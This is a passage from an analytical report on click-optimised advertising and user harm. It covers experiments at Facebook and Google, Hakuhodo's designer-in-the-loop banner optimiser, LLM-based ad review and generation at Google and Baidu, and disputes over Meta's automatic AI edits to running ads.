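where *b* is negative, because fewer people refuse larger offers. Half refuse when the offer is exp(−*a*/*b*), and this is the median valuation. If *a* were 1.73 and *b* were −0.5, for example, it would be about $32.

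The median was $31.95 a month for people without advertisements and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from $3.06 a month lower for people with advertisements to $1.25 higher. (The paper labels this interval as the median without advertisements minus the median with them, which doesn't fit the two medians.) A true difference of $3.18 would have had an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

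This is precise compared with the value people place on Facebook, because $3.18 is only about 10% of that value. But $3.18 is also exactly what Facebook then earned per user per month worldwide, although it earned $16.10 in the United States and Canada. The experiment therefore can't rule out a cost to users close to Facebook's average worldwide revenue per user.

People with advertisements also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. They may have followed advertisements to other sites, or they may have enjoyed the feed less, as workers in the 2013 experiment apparently enjoyed their task less when they saw annoying banners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They suggest that advertisements may annoy users only slightly, or that useful discoveries may offset the annoyance.

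### What the Facebook experiment can't show

The experiment compared the usual mixture of advertisements with none, so it doesn't show whether click-optimised advertisements are better or worse than others. Benefits from useful advertisements could hide the harm caused by misleading ones. The survey also took place before Meta released its first model for writing advertising text.

A median barely reflects effects on a small group. If advertisements ruined Facebook for one user in a hundred, the median would move only from about the 50th-lowest valuation in a hundred to the 49th. The researchers found no significant difference in any region, or among light or heavy users, but they report no separate results for older people or people in debt.

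How much people value Facebook is also an incomplete measure of harm. Someone who loses money to an advertised investment scheme may still value Facebook for keeping in touch with friends. People who left because of advertisements could not take part in the survey. This probably didn't distort the result much, because users with advertisements had held their accounts slightly longer on average than users without them.

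Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research. Their access made the experiment possible, but it is also a reason for independent replication. One co-author, Nils Wernerfelt, told Pavlus, a science writer, that "maybe some of the regulatory zeal against online advertising is misplaced". The result is a reasonable argument against assuming that all advertising makes people worse off, but a much weaker one against rules for scams or deceptive buttons, because the experiment didn't test those separately.

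For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds before the 2020 US election. They found no detectable effect on outcomes including political knowledge, polarisation and turnout. Most presidential advertisements went to the parties' own supporters and many asked for donations, so they had limited scope to change anyone's mind. The result is evidence against large political effects, but the experiment didn't test commercial deception.

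The ad-blocker experiment by Lin and colleagues gives a less favourable picture of advertising. Among people who had not used a blocker before, installing one led to fewer regrets about purchases and better well-being. Such regret is a harm that a survey about the value of Facebook would largely miss. Blockers also remove pop-ups and other intrusive formats across the web, whereas the Facebook experiment covered only advertisements in the feed. However, people know when they have installed a blocker, which may influence how they say they feel.

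Lin and colleagues also found that people value ad blockers very differently. Some refused to remove theirs even for more than $100, and a similar number refused to install one even for a large payment.

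## Keeping a designer in the loop: Hakuhodo's banner system

Experiments like Facebook's measure how advertisements affect people after they run, but a person can also judge a design beforehand. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds this judgement into the search for a design. The team, from the Japanese advertising group Hakuhodo DY Holdings and a national research institute, AIST, warns in its ethical statement that click models could lead to "overly attention-grabbing designs that may unnecessarily encourage user clicks". They argue that working with a designer reduces this risk, but add that further safeguards and ethical guidelines would make such systems more robust.

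### How the system searches

The designer starts with a finished banner. The software shows two altered versions, the designer picks the better one, and the software uses the choice to prepare the next pair. Hakuhodo DY Holdings calls the system a prototype.

The system can change either a banner's colours or its layout. For colours, it reduces the banner to a palette of about four to seven colours and leaves the brightest and darkest unchanged, because changing those often looks unnatural. Each remaining colour has a red, a green and a blue value, so a six-colour palette gives (6 − 2) × 3 = 12 numbers to adjust. For layout, it adjusts the position and size of each element. Neither mode rewrites the text, so the system can't add a made-up discount or guarantee.

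A separate model predicts each version's CTR from the image alone. Hakuhodo trained it on its own past banners and their actual click rates. The system then looks for the design that solves

maximise *f*(*x*) subject to *c*(*x*) ≥ λ

where *x* is the list of numbers describing a design, *f*(*x*) is how much the designer likes it, *c*(*x*) is its predicted CTR and λ is the lowest predicted CTR the system will accept.

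Designers find it easier to compare two banners than to score one, so the system infers *f* from their choices. It assumes that

P(designer picks x₁ over x₂) = Φ( (f(x₁) − f(x₂)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ turns any number into a probability and σ represents inconsistency in the designer's choices. If the designer likes two banners equally, each has a 50% chance. If σ is 1 and one banner scores a point higher, it has a 76% chance.

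Fifty choices can cover only a tiny part of the possible designs. The system estimates the rest with Gaussian processes, statistical models that calculate the likely value of an untried design from similar ones and how uncertain that estimate is. One models the designer's taste and another predicted CTR.

Suppose the search comes down to three banners and the minimum CTR is 1%:

| Banner | Designer's liking | Predicted CTR |
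|---|---|---|
| Bright and crowded | 3 | 1.4% |
| Clear and balanced | 8 | 1.1% |
| Pale and elegant | 9 | 0.7% |

Hakuhodo's system chooses the balanced banner because, of the two that meet the minimum for clicks, it better suits the designer's taste. A system that maximises clicks would choose the bright one. The pale banner suits the designer's taste best but falls below the minimum.

During the search, the system doesn't yet know these values for certain. It chooses which two banners to show by maximising

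P( c(x₁) ≥ λ and c(x₂) ≥ λ ) × E[ max( f(x₁), f(x₂) ) ]

The first part is the chance that both banners meet the minimum, and the second is the expected liking for whichever of the two turns out better. Suppose the bright, balanced and pale banners have a 95%, 80% and 10% chance of meeting the minimum. Iwai and colleagues simplify the calculation by treating these chances as independent, which gives:

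| Pair | Chance that both qualify | Expected liking for the better one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and balanced | 76% | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Balanced and pale | 8% | 9.5 | 0.8 |
| Bright and pale | 9.5% | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The designer therefore sees the bright banner and the balanced one. Without the first part of the formula, the system would have shown the balanced and pale banners, and the designer would have spent time on one that probably can't run. The formula works as intended only while the liking scores are positive, because with negative scores a low chance of qualifying would make a pair look better.

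The researchers tested the search on a real banner design with simulated choices. They set the minimum predicted CTR at the average for 1,000 random recolourings, a lenient standard that about half of random designs would probably meet. About 90% of the system's proposed designs met it. The click model scores an image in only 0.3 milliseconds, so the system could easily check each pair and remove the remaining failures before the designer sees them.

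### Whether designers can predict clicks

Before building the system, the team asked 12 professional designers to rank three sets of banners that had already run. Each set had three versions of a banner that differed slightly in features such as colour and layout. The designers ranked each set once by preference and once by the CTR they expected.

Only 3 of the 36 guesses about CTR matched the actual order. Three banners can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would get about six right on average. The shortfall doesn't show that designers are worse than chance, because even if the 36 guesses were independent, random guessing would get three or fewer right about one time in eight.

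The 36 guesses also weren't independent, because they all concerned the same three sets, and one unusual banner could mislead all 12 designers. All three correct guesses came from the same set. The researchers publish the order of the actual click rates but not the rates or the number of impressions, so some of the orders may be due to chance.

The designers' preferences didn't match the click rates either. In two of the three sets, the banner that most designers liked best had the lowest CTR. Of the 36 preference rankings, 23 were closer to the reverse of the actual CTR order than to the order itself. About 18 would be expected if preferences and clicks were unrelated.

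Iwai and colleagues conclude that software should handle CTR and leave designers free to judge appearance. The survey also gives some support to their safeguard, which can make a difference only if designers sometimes prefer banners that draw fewer clicks. Three sets are too few to show how often that happens.

### The study of 11 designers

Eleven designers from a Japanese agency then tried the system. They recoloured two banners made for the study, one for a smartphone and one for home Wi-Fi, using the CTR minimum for one banner and no minimum for the other. The task order and which banner had the minimum were random. Each task involved 50 choices and took about three and a half minutes, an average of 4.2 seconds per choice.

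Afterwards the 11 designers answered a questionnaire with seven-point scales. Three questions were about how the system handled CTR, and 7, 9 and 7 designers respectively answered them favourably. The fourth was about stress, and 9 designers answered on the low-stress side.

In interviews, one designer said that the system "reduced the effort needed to consider CTR". This is partly because the researchers had told participants to judge only their own preference when the minimum was on, and both preference and CTR when it was off. In the paper, the researchers also thank a team at Hakuhodo DY ONE, another company in the group, for taking part, so at least some participants may have had a reason to avoid criticising the system.

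Some comments suggest that the minimum CTR improved the designs. One participant said that the candidates were easier to see and "avoided eyestrain". Another complained of getting "ridiculously bad ones" without it. This is mild evidence that click prediction doesn't always favour harsher design. Random recolouring produces many banners that are hard to read, and people are unlikely to click on text they can't read, so a minimum CTR can remove designs that are bad for everyone. Clicks and comfort are more likely to conflict among designs with very high CTRs, which this system does not particularly favour.

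Six of the designers later tried the layout mode and were also positive. One said that layout affects CTR more than colour does because it guides the eye. This also makes layout riskier, since software that can move and resize elements could make a price prominent and the conditions hard to find. Before a layout session, the designer can set rules, such as requiring certain elements to line up or not overlap. A similar rule could keep the conditions of an offer above a minimum size.

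### A minimum CTR without a maximum

The method's main protection is that a design gains no advantage from extra predicted clicks once it passes the minimum. In the three-banner example, raising the bright banner's predicted CTR from 1.4% to 5% would not change the result. By contrast, training at JD.com and Meta kept pushing the generators towards whatever their reward models predicted would draw more clicks.

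But the system doesn't penalise a suspiciously high CTR. Suppose a fourth banner contains a fake play button and has a predicted CTR of 3%, and the designer gives it 8.5 because the button looks good. The system would choose that banner, but would reject it if the designer had given it 7. The outcome therefore depends entirely on whether the designer lowers the score enough because of the deception.

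A higher minimum also leaves the designer with less influence. At 1.2%, only the bright, crowded banner in the example qualifies, so the system picks the same banner as one that only maximises clicks. Advertisers have a commercial reason to ask for a high minimum, and the method doesn't limit how high they can set it.

A fixed maximum for predicted CTR would be crude, because an honest banner for a popular product can have a high CTR. The system could instead send any design with an unusually high predicted CTR to someone who checks why people would click on it.

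All this assumes that the predictions are accurate. Iwai and colleagues made the same assumption and did not run the finished banners online, citing cost, timing, the need for clients to cooperate and ethical considerations. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) warns that when designs can vary in many ways, it can be hard to train a model that reliably picks the best one. Applying a minimum is easier, because the model only has to separate adequate designs from poor ones. Still, Hakuhodo's model learned from finished banners, whose click rates also depend on the product and the audience, so it may be less reliable at comparing two colour schemes for the same product.

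### Designers' taste and users' interests

None of the people who would see the banners took part in the study, so they did not rate the results for annoyance, strain or honesty. The researchers also did not compare the final designs with ones that a click-maximising system would have produced. The study therefore shows that designers liked working this way, but not that their choices protected anyone.

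Designers probably share some of users' interests. Like many participants in the University of Washington survey, they dislike clutter and clashing colours. But a designer's training doesn't help them judge whether a claim is true, and a beautifully designed banner can still be misleading. The Wi-Fi banner in the study promised no cancellation fees and up to two free months. Checking such promises for a real product would mean reading the contract.

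The designers also work for an agency whose clients want clicks. One participant liked being able to tell clients that the designs were "backed up by thousands of data". That claim could help a designer defend a restrained banner to a client who wants a more attention-grabbing one, but it could equally help sell a misleading banner with a high predicted CTR.

### The right to reject both designs

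The designer must choose one of the two banners, even if both are misleading. The system still treats the choice as evidence that the designer likes that banner, and the next pair may resemble it. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a study with 360 participants, every interface let people answer "I don't know" or say they were satisfied with a result. A reviewer of advertisements would also need to be able to reject both designs and give a reason, which the software could treat as a constraint.

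Koyama and Goto, two of the Hakuhodo paper's co-authors, had already made a broader objection in *BO as Assistant* (2022), warning that systems which put a designer inside the search may reduce the designer's agency and creativity. They propose that the designer work as usual while the software monitors the work and offers suggestions. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) similarly notes that fully system-led optimisation often leaves out the designer's intuition and experience. A designer who leads the work can remove a misleading element directly, while one who only picks between pairs has to wait for a version without it.

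Dentsu, another large Japanese agency, involves people later in the process. According to the company's site Dentsu-ho, Dentsu's software combines elements into thousands or tens of thousands of banners, some of them unusable, and ranks them by predicted click-through rate. The people using the software pick a few of the top-ranked banners, and a designer checks and adjusts those before they run.

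This gives the designer more freedom to fix an individual banner than Hakuhodo's system does, but less influence over which banners are available. If people look at only the top 20 of 10,000 banners, the click model has already filtered out 99.8% of the designs. Banners that mislead people into clicking, and banners whose CTR the model has overestimated, are more likely to appear in that top group than in a random sample.

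### Reviewing billions of advertisements

Hakuhodo's designers worked on two banners each, but large platforms have to review far more. Wallace, Qiao and colleagues (2024) say in *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* that Google has to classify billions of advertisements. Reviewing a billion advertisements for ten seconds each would take about 1,500 people working full-time for a year. It would take more than 90,000 people if they spent ten minutes on each, which might be enough to visit the advertiser's page and read the conditions of an offer.

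Platforms therefore rely on software for most of the work. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes using large language models to find violations before advertisements enter the auction, partly because human review capacity is limited. Google tested the method by checking image advertisements against its policy on sexual content. A model can usually recognise nudity from the picture alone, but it needs facts about a supplement to recognise a false claim about it.

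People can still decide what the software looks for. In *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (2024), a language model proposes written descriptions of images that would break a policy, human experts refine them, and the software searches for images that match. An hour of expert work on a description can affect millions of decisions, compared with a few hundred at most for an hour of checking single advertisements. However, an error in a description also affects every decision based on it.

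Small inconsistencies matter because dishonest advertisers, as Wallace and colleagues report, submit many similar advertisements in the hope that some will get through. If reviewers catch 95% of the versions and each decision is independent, someone who submits 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved. In response, the researchers had a language model judge the advertiser as a whole, using its advertisements, web domains, targeting and other information. The main purpose was to stop the system from wrongly flagging honest advertisers. The method was 95% accurate, though only on a small test set.

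### Whether reviewers catch misleading content

There is little direct evidence on how well people catch misleading advertisements when they work alongside software. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a paper on online content in general, notes that even expert reviewers vary in accuracy because some cases are ambiguous, some require local knowledge, and policies change quickly.

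People may also accept a machine's judgement too readily (automation bias). The Hakuhodo study provides only slight evidence on this. The researchers told the designers that the click model had been validated, and a few still didn't fully trust it. But the designers were free to ignore clicks and had no machine judgement to overrule, so the study didn't test whether their scepticism would lead them to overrule one.

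Whether people see a language model's output before or after making their own judgement probably affects how much they defer to it. The paper on human raters describes using a model to make the decision itself, to look for errors in a person's decision, or to give the person information while they decide. A reviewer may look less closely at an advertisement that a model has already labelled "safe", but their first judgement stays independent if the model checks for errors only afterwards.

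A platform could measure this by mixing advertisements known to be misleading into its reviewers' normal work. For each one, it would randomly show the reviewer a machine verdict of "safe", a verdict of "misleading" or no verdict. If reviewers caught 80% of them with no verdict but only 50% after seeing "safe", the software would be making human review worse when it matters most.

At JD.com, professionals using written guidelines judged unsuitable about 40% of the backgrounds made by a model trained only on clicks, so people will reject machine-made designs when they know what to look for. Those faults were visible in the picture, but often nothing in the picture shows that a claim is false.

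### Changes after approval

Even careful review fails if the platform changes the advertisement afterwards. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, Gray (2026) reports that agencies complain that Meta turns on many AI edits by default. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing said that Meta could also apply new edits to advertisements already running.

Ori Gold, head of the agency Bench Media, gave examples of cropping that hid a disclaimer and rewording that changed the meaning of an offer. Gold said this didn't happen in every campaign but was common enough for the agency to check for it routinely, and warned that a variation could have a higher click-through rate and still be "misleading to the customer". These accounts come from a few agencies with a commercial interest in remaining necessary, so they don't show how often the edits mislead people.

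The edits can also help. Edge Marketing tested an AI-generated background for an online shop, keeping the product image and text the same. The new version brought five purchases in a month, while the original brought none. But the new version also received twice the spending. If both versions had been equally effective per dollar, there would still have been about a 13% chance of all five purchases coming from the new one. Harangi drew no broad conclusion from the test.

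In November 2026, Hutchinson's *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* described a problem found by Bram Van der Hallen, a marketing adviser. Meta's tools could take discounts from a shop's website and add them to a copied advertisement, even though the shop had turned promotions off on the original. Advertisers can prevent this through a separate setting in another Meta tool. The discounts may well have been genuine, but even a genuine offer can mislead if it has expired or excludes the product shown.

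The risk is greater where the wording needs specialist approval. In October, *AI In Regulated Paid Media* (Jensen, 2026) advised advertisers in regulated industries to audit the Google and Meta settings that can alter approved advertisements. For example, if a lawyer approves a loan advertisement with its interest rate and conditions, the approval no longer applies once a crop removes the conditions.

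According to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), Meta also planned to make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself turns on. Earlier wording made advertisers responsible for the output of AI tools they chose to use. At least one agency, Exverus, pulled running ads to remove unwanted changes.

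Meta has since postponed the new terms indefinitely. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, attributes the delay to objections about the collection of data from business websites. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, confirmed on 10 November that the terms would not take effect as scheduled. It therefore remains unsettled who should be responsible for an edit that nobody requested.

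Making advertisers responsible gives them a reason to check for mistakes, but it weakens Meta's reason to prevent them. Meta can test an editing feature once for everyone, while thousands of advertisers would each have to discover the same fault.

### What a reviewer would need

Hakuhodo asked designers which banner they preferred. A reviewer whose job is to protect users needs different questions, ideally ones whose answers others can check, such as whether the linked page offers what the advertisement promises, whether each button does what its label suggests, and whether people can read the conditions at the size shown on a phone. Existing rules can supply some of the criteria. For example, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority says that its advertising code applies however the content was made, including on automated platforms (ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*).

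The reviewer also needs enough time and information to answer. Four seconds is enough to decide which of two colour schemes looks better, but not to check a cancellation fee. Advertisers choosing among AdLlama's few short texts were in a better position to judge them.

Gold and David Halter, an executive at Dentsu, both said that the time automation saves in production can end up being spent on review. Platforms could reduce this work by highlighting what has changed since the last approval, so the reviewer doesn't have to compare every version from scratch.

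Finally, when someone rejects an advertisement, it has to be stopped. Reviewers who work under a cap on lost revenue, like the disputed cap at Meta, may recognise a scam but be unable to remove it. An agency's designer has a similar problem if the client can overrule any objection to an advertisement that sells.

Approval should also apply to a specific version. A platform could store the approved image and text and refuse to show a changed version until someone approves it. This would make testing thousands of variants much slower, so Gold's agency compromises by letting Meta's software decide who sees which approved advertisement, while people keep tight control over the wording and design. The software can still favour the most sensational approved versions, but it can't alter them to make them more misleading.

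## Changing what is optimised: Google's long-term measure and quality terms

Human review can stop a misleading advertisement after a system has produced it. A platform can also change the score that its systems maximise, so that misleading designs no longer score highest. This may make commercial sense, because people who click on an advertisement and find a disappointing page may click on fewer advertisements in future.

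Individual advertisers have much less reason than the search company to care whether users trust advertisements. If a fake download button makes someone distrust every advertisement on a search page, the advertiser who placed it loses very little, but the search company loses some of that person's future clicks on all advertisements. The company can miss this loss for some time if it only counts clicks. *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption* (2023) cites earlier research which found that low-quality news articles were more likely to attract clicks, and that bad experiences with news services made users less satisfied.

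### Learning to ignore advertisements

The best-known evidence that disappointing users costs platforms money comes from Google's search advertisements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied "ads blindness" and "sightedness", lasting falls and rises in people's willingness to click on advertisements.

An ordinary A/B test can't easily measure blindness. Running it for months gives people time to learn, but the difference in clicks then combines the direct effect of the new advertisements with the effect of any change in people's attitude to advertisements. The effect of attitude is often much smaller, so a holiday or an update elsewhere in the system can hide it.

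*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) explains how the same researchers separated the two effects. After the test, they showed both groups the same advertisements. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen earlier.

This gives no result until the test ends, which can take several months. So each day the team also picked a fresh group of people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. Suppose that on day 60 the fresh group clicks on 3.00% of advertisements, while people who have seen the new version from the start click on 2.85%. Both groups see the same version that day, so two months of exposure has reduced willingness to click by 5%.

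The researchers tracked people with cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone who deletes their cookies or switches devices drops out of their group, so the method probably understates the effect.

In ten tests of changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The curves were close to

L(t) = L_final × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

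where L(t) is the learned change after time *t*, L_final is the level at which it settles, and τ sets how long learning takes. One learning speed fitted all ten reasonably well. People became less willing to click after seeing or clicking on low-quality advertisements and more willing after better ones. The researchers measured quality by the advertisement's relevance and the quality of the landing page, the page that it links to.

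They also built a model that predicts the learned change from quality measures available in a short test. The model was based on few observations because each took about three months to produce. The effects of changes to the page's visual design were much harder to predict, so the model is less useful for assessing flashy or cluttered design than for assessing irrelevant advertisements and poor landing pages.

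### A gain today and a loss over a year

Revenue from search advertising is

searches × advertisements per search × clicks per advertisement × price per click.

A short test mostly captures the immediate change in this product. A long-term estimate also has to include the learned change in clicks per advertisement.

Suppose a platform admits more sensational advertisements and revenue immediately rises by 5%. Users gradually become 10% less willing to click, with τ equal to two months. If nothing else changes, revenue at time *t* is 1.05 × (1 − 0.10 × (1 − e^(−t/2))) times its old level:

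| Time since the change | Learned fall in willingness to click | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +5.0% |
| 1 month | 3.9% | +0.9% |
| 3 months | 7.8% | −3.2% |
| 12 months | 10.0% | −5.5% |

A two-week test would show an average gain of 3.8%, and the platform would probably keep the change, but over the full year it would lose 3.8%.

Google used its results to change its auction in 2011, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click, and to cut the number of advertisements on mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, but they worked for Google and their account of it gives no revenue figures. Showing fewer advertisements is also different from removing the misleading ones.

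These decisions are more than a decade old, and later work has developed the idea in theory. *User Response in Ad Auctions* (Cai, Feng and Liaw, 2023) describes an auction in which the advertisements a user sees in one round change that user's click-through rate in the next. To maximise long-term revenue, the auction has to count each advertisement's effect on future clicks as well as its immediate value.

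### How a quality term reverses a ranking

Evidence about Google's more recent practice comes from the US government's antitrust case against the company. In October 2023 Adam Juda, a Google employee who had helped create the ranking formula, explained it in court. Google calls the score long-term value (LTV), and its simplified form is

LTV = bid × predicted CTR − β

where β is a cost that grows as the advertisement's quality falls. Google shows an advertisement only if its score is above zero.

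According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 16 (Afternoon Session)* (2023), Google trains models to predict the quality of an advertisement's text and of its landing page. The training data comes from people who answer questions about examples, including whether an advertisement is misleading.

Suppose an exaggerated advertisement competes with an accurate one. The figures below are for a thousand impressions:

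| | Exaggerated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Predicted CTR | 3% | 2% |
| Bid × predicted clicks | $30 | $20 |
| β | $16 | $2 |
| Score | $14 | $18 |

Without β, the exaggerated advertisement wins and pays $0.67 per click, the lowest bid that would keep it ahead. Its 30 clicks bring Google $20. With β, the accurate advertisement wins and pays $0.80 per click, and its 20 clicks bring in $16. Google gives up $4 now in the hope of keeping users willing to click.

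The exaggerated advertisement can still win if its seller bids more than $1.13, so β raises the bid it needs but does not exclude it unless β is very large. In an invented example that Google's lawyer showed the court, the highest bidder offered $4 per click but scored −5 and would not have appeared even without competitors. Juda also said that on a large majority of searches, advertisers want to appear but Google's systems rate their advertisements as too poor to show.

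Meta's help pages describe a similar score, calculated by multiplying the bid by the estimated chance that the viewer will take the action the advertiser wants, then adding a value for quality. Signs of low quality include people hiding the advertisement and wording that is sensational or withholds information. A low quality value, like Meta's penalty bids for suspected scammers, makes an advertisement less competitive without banning it. Meta still showed scams billions of times a day, so a quality term doesn't keep out all fraud.

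### Critics and the court evidence

In Google's usage, "quality" covers more than honesty and even includes expected CTR. Juda's example of a better advertisement replaced "we sell flowers" with "we sell beautiful fresh roses, super deal now". The new text is more informative if the shop really has a special offer but worse for users if it doesn't, and a rater who sees only the search and the advertisement can't tell which is the case.

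A Google paper for Britain's competition regulator, discussed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial Proceedings* (2023), describes LTV as weighing predicted benefits to Google against predicted costs to Google. Juda replied that the quality signals also capture some benefits to users and advertisers. The full formula is blacked out in the public copies of the documents, so outsiders can't check how much weight those benefits receive.

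Internal slides that Google had to disclose call β a "blindness" cost, which shows that the idea behind the 2015 study had become part of the auction. The same slides describe pricing tools "specifically designed to extract value from advertisers" and "not designed to focus on the user"; other parts of the auction are meant to do that.

One pricing tool, called squashing, moves every predicted CTR in an auction towards the highest. Suppose two advertisers each bid $1.00 and have predicted CTRs of 4% and 2%. Ignoring β, the winner pays $0.50 per click. If squashing raises the loser's predicted CTR to 3%, the winner pays $0.75. Squashing also reduces the advantage of a high predicted CTR, which might weaken clickbait, but that was not its purpose. Juda denied that the company could directly raise prices this way and said that 40% of click prices fell when Google launched squashing.

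Digiday reports a 2016 email in which the Google executive Jerry Dischler wrote that "we never really had market pressure to clean up advertising". Dischler also testified that Google had adjusted its auctions when under pressure to meet revenue forecasts, in some cases raising prices by as much as 10%. His testimony is about prices rather than clickbait, but it shows that short-term targets can influence the auction even at a company that measures long-term effects.

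Weak competition may add to the problem, because disappointed users are less likely to leave when they have few alternatives. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounts its finding that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. But users can ignore advertisements without switching search engines, so even a monopolist loses money from ads blindness.

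### Rewarding a generator for accuracy

An auction with a quality term can only select among existing advertisements. The Chinese search company Baidu applies the same idea to a model that writes them. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes the longer text below an advertisement's title.

The model searches the web for information relevant to the user's query, then writes a draft. Two judge models check the draft against written rules and explain any faults, and the first model then revises it. One judge checks whether the draft includes useful knowledge, and the other checks whether the landing page supports every specific claim about functions, prices, offers and brands. A claim fails if the page doesn't mention it, even if it seems plausible.

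The reward for the final draft is

r = 1 × knowledge + 2 × landing-page consistency + 5 × predicted CTR

The first two scores are either 0 or 1, and predicted CTR is a fraction. An invented discount that raises predicted CTR from 12% to 14% adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to the reward, but the draft loses 2 if the judge detects it. Training would therefore favour inventing the discount only if the judge missed it more than 95% of the time.

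The researchers' own example shows that such a blind spot is possible. The first draft of an advertisement for electric pianos offered free shipping and a limited-time discount, neither of which appears in the landing-page text printed in the paper. The judge flagged only the free shipping, and the final version still advertised "limited-time discounts".

Overall, though, the revisions made the descriptions considerably more accurate:

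| System | Consistent with landing page | Includes relevant knowledge | Predicted CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's CTOP method, retrained for this task | 63.4% | 27.4% | 7.8% |
| Baidu's earlier system: same rewards, no revisions | 72.6% | 69.3% | 12.3% |
| Interactor without the judges' explanations | 70.6% | 63.6% | 12.3% |
| Interactor, second-to-last draft | 79.8% | 69.4% | 12.5% |
| Interactor, final draft | 87.2% | 71.5% | 12.4% |

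The explanations improved consistency the most. When the writer received only a pass or fail result for each draft, consistency was 70.6%, slightly lower than in the system without revisions. Using a smaller model as the judge lowered consistency only from 87.2% to 86.1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received detailed instructions but no training for the task, reached 56.4%.

The last revision raised consistency by 7.4 percentage points and lowered predicted CTR by only 0.1. Wei and colleagues explain that early drafts may contain attractive but unsupported claims, which the feedback removes.

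The study did not include a version trained without the landing-page reward, so the reward's own effect is unknown. A different model scored the final results, but it used the same rules as the judge in training, so it may make some of the same mistakes. The training judges agreed with people on just over 80% of 200 examples.

In a live test with more than 60 million impressions, Interactor raised advertising revenue by 0.74% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 1.40%). The numbers of daily users and searches per person did not change significantly. The share of descriptions that human reviewers gave the top grade was 7 percentage points higher for Interactor than for the earlier system. With 400 descriptions in each group, the improvement is probably real, though chance could explain some of it. The test did not measure false claims or user complaints.

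Baidu also filters the finished text with more than 100 rules and several models. The filter removed all of the more than 10,000 descriptions that people had marked as unsuitable, but the researchers don't say how many acceptable ones it would remove. It deletes 4.3% of health descriptions a day, while 14.1% failed the landing-page check on test data. Either some text that is inconsistent with the landing page gets through the filter, or the check fails some descriptions for harmless differences in wording.

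The landing page itself may contain false claims. If a seller invents a cure for tinnitus, an advertisement that repeats the claim would still be consistent with the page. Baidu's filter bans unsupported claims about treatment, which covers this case, but a false claim about a product's battery life could pass both the consistency check and the filter.

### What people do after the click

A platform can also learn from behaviour after the click. *Predicting Audio Advertisement Quality* (2018) measures audio advertisements that come with a clickable banner by their

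long click rate = clicks followed by a long enough stay ÷ times the advertisement played.

Suppose two advertisements each play 10,000 times. The first gets 200 clicks, 40 of which lead to a long stay, and the second gets 120 clicks, 90 of which do. The first has the higher CTR (2% against 1.2%), but the second has the higher long click rate (0.9% against 0.4%). Another version of the measure counts people instead of clicks, so one person who clicks repeatedly can't inflate it.

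Hides and complaints, such as Yahoo's offensiveness reports, record the reactions of people who never click. But someone may hide an advertisement because it is irrelevant or repetitive, which doesn't mean it was misleading. When Google stopped personalising advertisements for an experimental group, clicks on the button that closes them rose by 21%. Among the reasons people gave, "Seen this ad multiple times" rose by 29%.

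Whether people come back is closer to what a platform ultimately cares about than whether they click. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) found that showing two advertisements in a feed instead of none raised clicks and short-term revenue but lowered user satisfaction. Moving a single advertisement from sixth place to second had similar effects. At LinkedIn, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues designed experiments to track how different advertisements change members' behaviour over time (*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, 2019).

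The essayist Gwern tested banner advertisements on a personal website for nine months, switching them on or off by the day, and found that they substantially reduced total traffic. Because each switch applied to the whole site, the test could detect effects that spread between readers, for example when someone who dislikes the page doesn't share it. A test that assigns individual visitors to different versions would miss much of this.

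Return visits are slow to measure and hard to trace to one advertisement, since a person may see dozens in a visit. This makes them more useful for setting overall rules, such as how many advertisements to show, than for choosing between two headlines.

### Gaming the new measures

Advertisers can exploit these measures too. A seller can lengthen visits by splitting an article into a 30-page slideshow or hiding the price at the end. An app can make users hide its ads less often by making the close button harder to find. If a platform scores landing pages, a dishonest seller can show the platform's reviewers a harmless page and send users to another.

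Some measures are harder to manipulate because advertisers don't supply the data. Google's *About ad quality* says that the conversions an advertiser reports don't affect its quality rating, so the advertiser can't improve the rating by inventing sales. The rule also excludes honest sales records, which could show that people wanted what they clicked on.

Several measures are harder to game than one, because a slideshow that lengthens visits may also lead more people to hide the advertisement. But if a model is trained on a weighted sum of the measures, a good score on one can still offset a bad score on another. A minimum score for honesty would prevent this, provided the platform can measure honesty well enough to enforce it.

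### Harm that costs the platform little

A long-term revenue measure reflects harm only if people click less, leave or otherwise cost the platform money, so it can miss manipulation that keeps them clicking. Someone with a gambling problem may click on more and more betting advertisements, which would count as an improvement in willingness to click. The Google experiments also measured average changes across large groups, so growing distrust among a few badly harmed people could have little visible effect on the results.

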